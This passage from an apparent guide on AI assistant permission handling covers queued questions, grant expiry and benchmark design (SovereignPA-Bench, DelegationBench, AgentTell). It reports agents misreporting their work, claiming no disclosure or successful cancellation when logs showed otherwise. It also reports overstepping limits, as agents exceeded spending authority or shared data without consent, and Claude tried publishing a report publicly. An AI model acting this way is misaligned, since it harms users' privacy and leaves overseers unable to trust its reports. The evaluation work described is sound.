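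1. Finish everything that doesn't need the grant. The assistant should work out which parts of the task depend on the request and set only those aside.
2. Look for a way to need less. A service may accept details that the assistant enters by hand instead of access to an account. If the assistant does need access, it can look for a narrower version. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, in *PAuth*, contrast permission to make any transfer with permission to send $100 to Bob. The narrower version still needs a yes unless the task or a standing rule covers it.
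3. Refuse for now. The assistant closes the dialog or chooses "Not now", and doesn't save a permanent "never" for the user. If the only available refusal is final, it leaves the request open.
4. Queue the question for the user. The assistant should store who would receive what, for how long and why, together with the time by which it needs an answer. Silence must not count as a yes.
5. Report what it left undone. The report should state plainly which parts of the task are unfinished and what the assistant refused.

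Step 2 is risky because an alternative can be worse than the original request. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, an upload to a company drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. An assistant should check each alternative against the task, as it did the first request. It should also stop after a reasonable attempt, since repeated tries make it more likely that one gets past a check by mistake.

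### An overnight task

At 10 p.m., a user asks the assistant to prepare a conference expense claim that is due at noon the next day. The assistant has permission to read the receipts in a folder called Conference. The user has gone to bed by the time the assistant finds that the hotel bill is missing.

The assistant starts by entering the six receipts it has. The expense website offers to import card payments if the assistant connects the user's bank account. The assistant declines because it can type in the amounts from the receipts, so it no longer needs to ask the user about the connection.

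The hotel bill is probably in the user's email. The mail service in this example offers access to the whole mailbox until the user withdraws it, or to messages from one sender for a limited time. The second is enough to find the bill, but the user only authorised the assistant to read the folder. It leaves the mailbox unconnected, saves the unfinished claim and queues a question. In the morning, the user finds this message:

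> Your expense claim is ready except for the hotel bill, and I haven't submitted it. May I look for the bill in messages from Hotel Miramar? I would have access to those messages until noon today, when the claim is due. Or you can put the bill in the Conference folder yourself. I typed in the other amounts instead of connecting your bank account.

If the user says yes at 7:30, the assistant finds the bill, adds it and gives up the access without waiting for noon. The user can then check the claim and submit it.

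### Expiry and withdrawal

Suppose the user instead says yes at 3 p.m., after already adding the bill and submitting the claim. The user did approve, but the assistant no longer needs to open the mailbox and should not do so. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, studies how agents can make lasting changes based on an approval or a page that was valid earlier in the task but no longer authorises the action. An assistant should therefore check that an approval still applies immediately before using it, and ask again if the recipient, price or account has changed since the user answered.

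A queued question should expire when its answer stops being useful. A grant should end with the task unless the user chose a longer period, and it should also have a fixed time limit, because some sessions stay open for days. Standing rules can last longer, but "allow" rules also go out of date when a job or relationship changes. The assistant could list the rules the user hasn't needed for several months and offer to remove them.

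Users also need to be able to withdraw a grant before it expires. Of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions after setting them. Two of those allowed it only between sessions, so users couldn't make changes while an agent was in the middle of a long run. The researchers found no way to permanently remove Claude Cowork's access to a folder except through the computer's own settings, where those allowed it, or by uninstalling the app.

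Pressing a withdrawal button may also not remove all of the assistant's access. In *AC4A*, two permissions can cover the same data, so the assistant may still have access after the user removes one, and users have to keep track of the overlap themselves. It would be better for the assistant to show what it can still reach after a withdrawal. Similarly, Li and colleagues explain that agent skills able to write files can change the standing instructions an agent reads at the start of each session, and those changes remain after the user removes the skill.

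### What waiting costs

Answering a question usually takes the user very little time. In Yan's study, the people with rules spent an average of nine seconds on each question. But if a question comes up at 11 p.m. and the user sees it at 7:30 a.m., anything that depends on the answer waits eight and a half hours.

One reason Anthropic gave for auto mode is that users who had to keep approving actions couldn't start a large task and walk away. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three code changes for review. This is promotional material, but the agent would plausibly have achieved little if it had stopped at its first question.

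Deferral recovers some of this time, depending on the task. The expense claim lost almost no time because six of the seven receipts didn't need the mailbox and the user woke up before the deadline. If the claim had been due at midnight, the user would have missed the deadline. The assistant could have avoided this by checking the folder before the user went to bed. It can't foresee every request, but quickly checking what the task needs would often reveal the obvious ones while the user is still there to answer.

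Questions also accumulate when the assistant waits overnight, and a user who wakes up to fifteen of them may approve them all without reading. The assistant should drop any that the finished work has made unnecessary and put the most urgent first.

Yan suggests a short countdown for actions the user can reverse, after which the assistant goes ahead unless the user cancels. This could work well for someone at their desk, but a sleeping user can't cancel, so the action would be approved automatically.

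Some delays are harmful, such as when a clinic needs medical records for an appointment early the next day. The user can prepare by listing which requests justify a phone call at night, so that the assistant can wake them for the clinic's request but leave the hotel bill until morning.

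## Testing an assistant for permissions its user would refuse

An assistant that granted every permission would probably have finished the overnight expense claim by midnight. It would have connected the bank account, opened the whole mailbox and found the hotel bill. On a test that counts finished claims, it would score higher than the assistant that waited for its user's answer.

### Why finishing the task is the wrong score

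An assistant that grants every permission finishes most tasks, and a completion score doesn't show which of those permissions the user would have refused.

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) describes a simple program that makes bookings for a user but never asks a question. The program made the correct choice in 95% of test episodes. But in 38% it shared details the user wanted to be asked about first, and in 18% it exceeded its spending authority. It followed all of the user's instructions in only 51% of episodes.

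Task completion is also a poor measure of whether users got what they wanted. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on shopping and travel planning, with simulated users who hold back some preferences and form others along the way. With a standard prompt, four of the five models completed at least 91% of tasks, but none satisfied every preference in more than 26% of tasks.

### One request, two users

A builder can write one permission request and test it with two simulated users, one who would grant it and one who would refuse, while keeping everything else the same. The builder then varies how much the assistant can know about the user's preference.

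Suppose a running app requests each user's location, and both users have told the assistant to handle location requests from fitness apps, so the assistant may answer for them.

| Preference | User who would grant | User who would refuse | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | A rule allows running apps to have the location | A rule forbids it | Follow the rule |
| Inferable | The user considered and approved several similar requests | The user considered and refused them | Follow the earlier decisions |
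| Absent | No relevant record | No relevant record | Ask, or defer |

When the preference is absent, the assistant has the same information in both runs until it asks. Any answer it gives without asking is therefore wrong for one of the two users, so the builder doesn't need a panel of judges to decide whether the assistant should have asked.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) shows why pairs are useful. The benchmark has 156 scenarios in which a model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that mostly asks for permission when certain risky words appear. It agreed with human annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models tested. But in 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in one feature, such as whether the user can restore a deleted file, the rule's decision changed in only 9 (18.8%). The models' decisions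 changed in the intended direction in 45.8% to 70.8% of pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so comparing its score with the models' isn't fair, but the result shows that a high agreement score is possible with little sensitivity to the features that matter.

A test with only stated preferences would be too easy for many assistants. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules, they decided correctly between 97.3% and 100% of the time.

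A test needs at least two users. *AgentCIScope* (2026) uses three privacy personas to check which details a test should treat as protected. One shares as little as possible, another accepts what the task needs, and the third objects only when information is clearly unrelated to the recipient's role. The refusing user should also grant some other requests, because otherwise an assistant can pass by learning that this person always says no. Flemings and Annavaram note that the people in Wu and colleagues' study would approve sharing their location with one app but not another.

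The correct answer in each scenario should be the user's true preference, because Fawaz and colleagues warn that perfectly replicating a person's past behaviour may not serve that person's interests. A harder version of the test could add an approval labelled as hurried to the refusing user's history, so that an assistant that gives every past approval the same weight would fail.

### Testing what the assistant does

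A model's answers about how it would handle a request are a poor guide to its behaviour, though they are quicker to collect. Pochampally gave ten models the same 48 scenarios in two forms. In the first, the model judged a proposed action. In the second, it had to carry out the task with tools and could stop to ask the user at any point. Every model asked less often in the second form. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgements, but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question.

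The two forms differed in several ways, and Pochampally can't tell which difference caused the drop. Wording also matters, since equivalent ways of presenting the same decision changed one model's rate of choosing to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. The safest test therefore uses the assistant's real prompt, tools and permission screens.

### What to count

A builder needs at least four results from each test.

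1. Wrong yeses, as a share of the requests the user would refuse.
2. Wrong noes, as a share of the requests the user would grant.
3. Questions per task, with the unnecessary ones counted separately.
4. Grants that the final report mentions, as a share of all grants. The report should name the recipient and the data.

Tests should count wrong yeses and wrong noes separately because models differ in which mistake they tend to make, and the preference distance would hide this difference. In Pochampally's judgement test, GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 54.8% of the cases where most annotators would have held back, and held back in 19.4% of the cases where they would have acted. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 20.2% and 29.0%.

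The fourth count is necessary because reports leave out most of what an agent does. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared reports with logs in 5,115 coding sessions and found that the average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions, so few users would want a complete list, but they can't withdraw a permission if they don't know the agent granted it.

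### How SovereignPA-Bench works

SovereignPA-Bench is the most detailed test so far of whether a personal agent asks its user at the right times. Liu released it in July 2026 and later rebuilt it from scratch. The results here come from the rebuilt version.

The agent has to book or buy something on a platform that may try to steer it. The test covers 192 situations in 16 domains, including flights, babysitters, apartments and doctor's appointments. Each situation has a plain version and nine variants that each change one thing, such as adding a countdown or a form that requests too much data.

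At the start, the agent receives the user's request and standing instructions. It must choose the cheapest option that meets the user's requirements, stay within budget and buy no unwanted extras. It may share only what the service needs and must ask before sharing two named details. In some situations, it also needs approval for a high price. The agent also receives 12 personal details and a dated record of the user's past preferences. In one version of the record, the user doesn't need a nonstop flight in an old entry but does in a newer one. In another, the user hasn't decided and wants to be asked.

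The agent labels each question it asks as one of four kinds, and a program answers for the user.

| Kind of question | How the simulated user answers |
|---|---|
| Preference | States what they currently require |
| Consent to share a detail | Agrees if the service needs the detail, and otherwise refuses |
| Approval of a booking | Approves the option they would choose, and otherwise explains what is wrong with it |
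| Other | The program answers according to the question's content |

An agent succeeds only if it makes the right booking, shares no unneeded data, gets the required consents, stays within its spending authority and reports the result accurately. Liu counts unnecessary questions separately, so a builder can decide how many interruptions a better result is worth.

### How the models did

Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their success rates ranged from 2% to 82%. The table shows five of the models, followed by three simple programs that Liu wrote for comparison.

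| Agent | Success | Shared a detail without required consent | Required questions asked | Unnecessary questions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 82% | 2% | 82% | 0.03 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 53% | 9% | 70% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39% | 30% | 43% | 0.18 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 33% | 16% | 66% | 2.44 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2% | 34% | 6% | 1.45 |
| Program that asks when required | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
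| Program that always asks | 100% | 0% | 100% | 2.12 |
| Program that never asks | 51% | 38% | 0% | 0 |

The more successful models tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions. This is partly because the smallest models got stuck repeating themselves, but the pattern remained when Liu counted each distinct question only once. GLM-4.7-Flash asked more unnecessary questions than the program that always asks, yet missed a third of the required ones. Asking many questions is therefore no evidence that an assistant asks about the right things.

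The most common breach was skipping a required consent question. In the plain version, agents did this in 22% of episodes, even though their instructions named the details they had to ask about. DelegationBench found near-perfect rule-following, but Liu's models were mostly smaller, used little or no reasoning, and had to remember the rule while comparing options and filling in a form. An assistant that follows a rule in isolation may not follow it halfway through a task.

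In 97.9% of these breaches, the service needed the detail, so the simulated user would have agreed to share it. These were unauthorised grants rather than wrong yeses, and a builder who counts only wrong yeses would miss nearly all of the breaches. Unauthorised grants therefore need a separate count.

Requests for unneeded data produced more harmful errors. When a form had two added "recommended" fields, agents sent unneeded data in 58% of episodes, up from 2.4%. When the user's record included an instruction to ask about an undecided preference, agents asked in only 46% of episodes.

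A separate set of tests on cancelling subscriptions shows how much a stated preference can help. The platform offered a discount or a pause before it let the agent cancel. When the user had ruled out such offers beforehand, no agent accepted one in 1,343 episodes. When the user made the same request to cancel without ruling them out, agents accepted one in 168 of 1,343 episodes, and three models accounted for nearly all of these.

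Instructions to check everything helped less. Liu tried a checklist of the benchmark's requirements on two models, and success rose by 9 and 5 points.

### People answer less reliably than the simulated user

The program that always asks scores 100% because of how the simulated user behaves. Liu points out that the user's answers are fully informative, so an agent that asks before every step can succeed on every task. Unlike the hurried user of the weather skill, the simulated user also never tires, refuses every unneeded consent request and explains what is wrong with a bad booking.

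Liu's simulated users also all judge a consent request by whether the service needs the detail. The benchmark therefore can't measure whether an assistant distinguishes a user who would share a phone number with a restaurant from one who wouldn't. To test that, a builder has to add pairs of users who would answer the same request differently.

Users simulated by language models are too helpful as well. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers, who volunteered more information and complained less. Prompting one of the models to behave more like a person made some of its habits more realistic but made it less like people overall. *Lost in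 Simulation* (2026) also found simulated users more polite than real ones.

A builder can make a scripted user more realistic by having it approve a set share of the requests it should refuse. Running the test with shares of 0%, 25% and 50% would show how much the assistant depends on the user answering carefully. A realistic share has to be measured in real users.

The builder could estimate it by asking volunteers on a quiet day which requests they would refuse, then including some of those requests in a busy task a week or two later. Yan's study made a similar comparison within a single session. The builder doesn't have to repeat the whole test with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest using a smaller set of easy and hard tasks that covers every domain, then checking that the ranking of agents stays the same.

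### Checking the log instead of the report

A test can't rely on the assistant's own account of what it did. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) ran 7,630 sessions in which browser agents held private information about a user and were told not to disclose it. The agents disclosed it in 4,663 sessions (61.1%). In about 1,600 of those (34.5%), the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing, although the websites' access logs recorded the disclosure. A tester who believed the agents' reports would have passed those sessions. The websites were simple imitations, so the rates on real sites could differ.

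Agents in other tests also misreported what they had done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review a set of files and often left some unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete reviews came with a misleading report. In Liu's cancellation tests, agents failed to cancel in 440 episodes with obstacles, and in 184 of those they told the user they had succeeded.

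The builder should therefore count grants using both the permission system's log and the data that left the device, then compare the assistant's report with both. Liu's benchmark searches everything the agent submits for the user's personal details. This includes free-text notes, where some agents included a health condition that nobody had asked for.

Automatic checks of a log can also go wrong. Pochampally's strictest rule accepted only 600 of 1,011 tool calls as matching the intended action, mostly because of formatting differences. Two people reviewed a sample and estimated that about 95% matched. It is worth having someone read a sample of the log before trusting the counts.

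### An example with 200 requests

Suppose a test contains 200 requests, of which the user would grant 160 and refuse 40. An assistant that grants every request is right 80% of the time, but it grants all 40 that the user would refuse.

A more selective assistant grants 120 requests, 2 of them wrongly. It refuses 20, 4 of them wrongly, and asks the user about the other 60, of which the user would grant 38 and refuse 22. If the user considers each question, asking adds no errors. If the user approves half of the 22 unwanted requests by reflex, the number of wrong yeses rises from 2 to 13.

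| Assistant | Wrong yeses, considered answers | Wrong yeses, half of refusals become a reflexive yes | Wrong noes | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants everything | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 160 | 0 |
| Asks every time | 0 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Selective | 2 | 13 | 4 | 60 |

A careless scoring rule could reverse the result. The selective assistant gives 134 correct answers without asking. If the test counts each time an assistant asks as a failure, the selective assistant's accuracy is 67%, below the 80% for granting everything. If the test counts each time as a success, the assistant that always asks gets a perfect score.

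The results in the table also depend on how the simulated user answers. Asking every time produces the fewest errors when the user considers each answer, but when the user answers reflexively, it produces more wrong yeses than the selective assistant, even before allowing for the fatigue that 200 questions would cause. Which assistant is best overall depends on how bad the builder considers each error and each question.

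The share of wrong yeses also depends on the denominator. The selective assistant's 2 wrong yeses are 1% of all requests, 1.7% of those it granted and 5% of those the user would refuse. The last figure is the most useful for comparing assistants, because adding easy requests to the test doesn't lower it.

### What a test with no failures can show

Suppose an improved assistant makes no wrong yeses at all. Its true rate may still be above zero, because a rare error can fail to appear in a short test. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no wrong yes in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

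(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 in cases such as a drug trial where no patient suffered a particular side effect. For smaller samples, the exact formula is better.

| Requests with no wrong yes | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
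| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |

GPT-5.5 never approved the wrong account in its 8 runs of Hossen's test, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 31%. The cookie-banner trials had 10 runs per model and banner, so where a model scored 0 out of 10, the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

Here n should count only requests that the user would refuse, because a wrong yes is impossible on the others. In the 200-request test, n is 40 and the limit is about 7%, not the 1.5% that 3/200 would suggest. To lower the limit to 1%, the builder needs about 300 requests that the user would refuse, with no wrong yes. For bank details or health records, the builder might want 99% confidence, which raises the limit to about 4.6/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends choosing the confidence level to suit the purpose.

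The formula is also valid only if the requests are independent. Running 10 scenarios 30 times each gives 300 results, but if the assistant handles each scenario in much the same way every time, those results provide little more information than 10 would. Liu allows for this by treating all versions of a situation as one unit when estimating uncertainty. A builder with a limited budget usually learns more from testing new scenarios than from repeating old ones.

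Even a large test covers only the kinds of request it contains and the version of the assistant tested, so a new model or a changed prompt requires another run. The 3/n limit also depends on detecting every wrong yes, so it doesn't apply if the builder took the count of zero from the assistant's own reports. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before trusting a count of zero.
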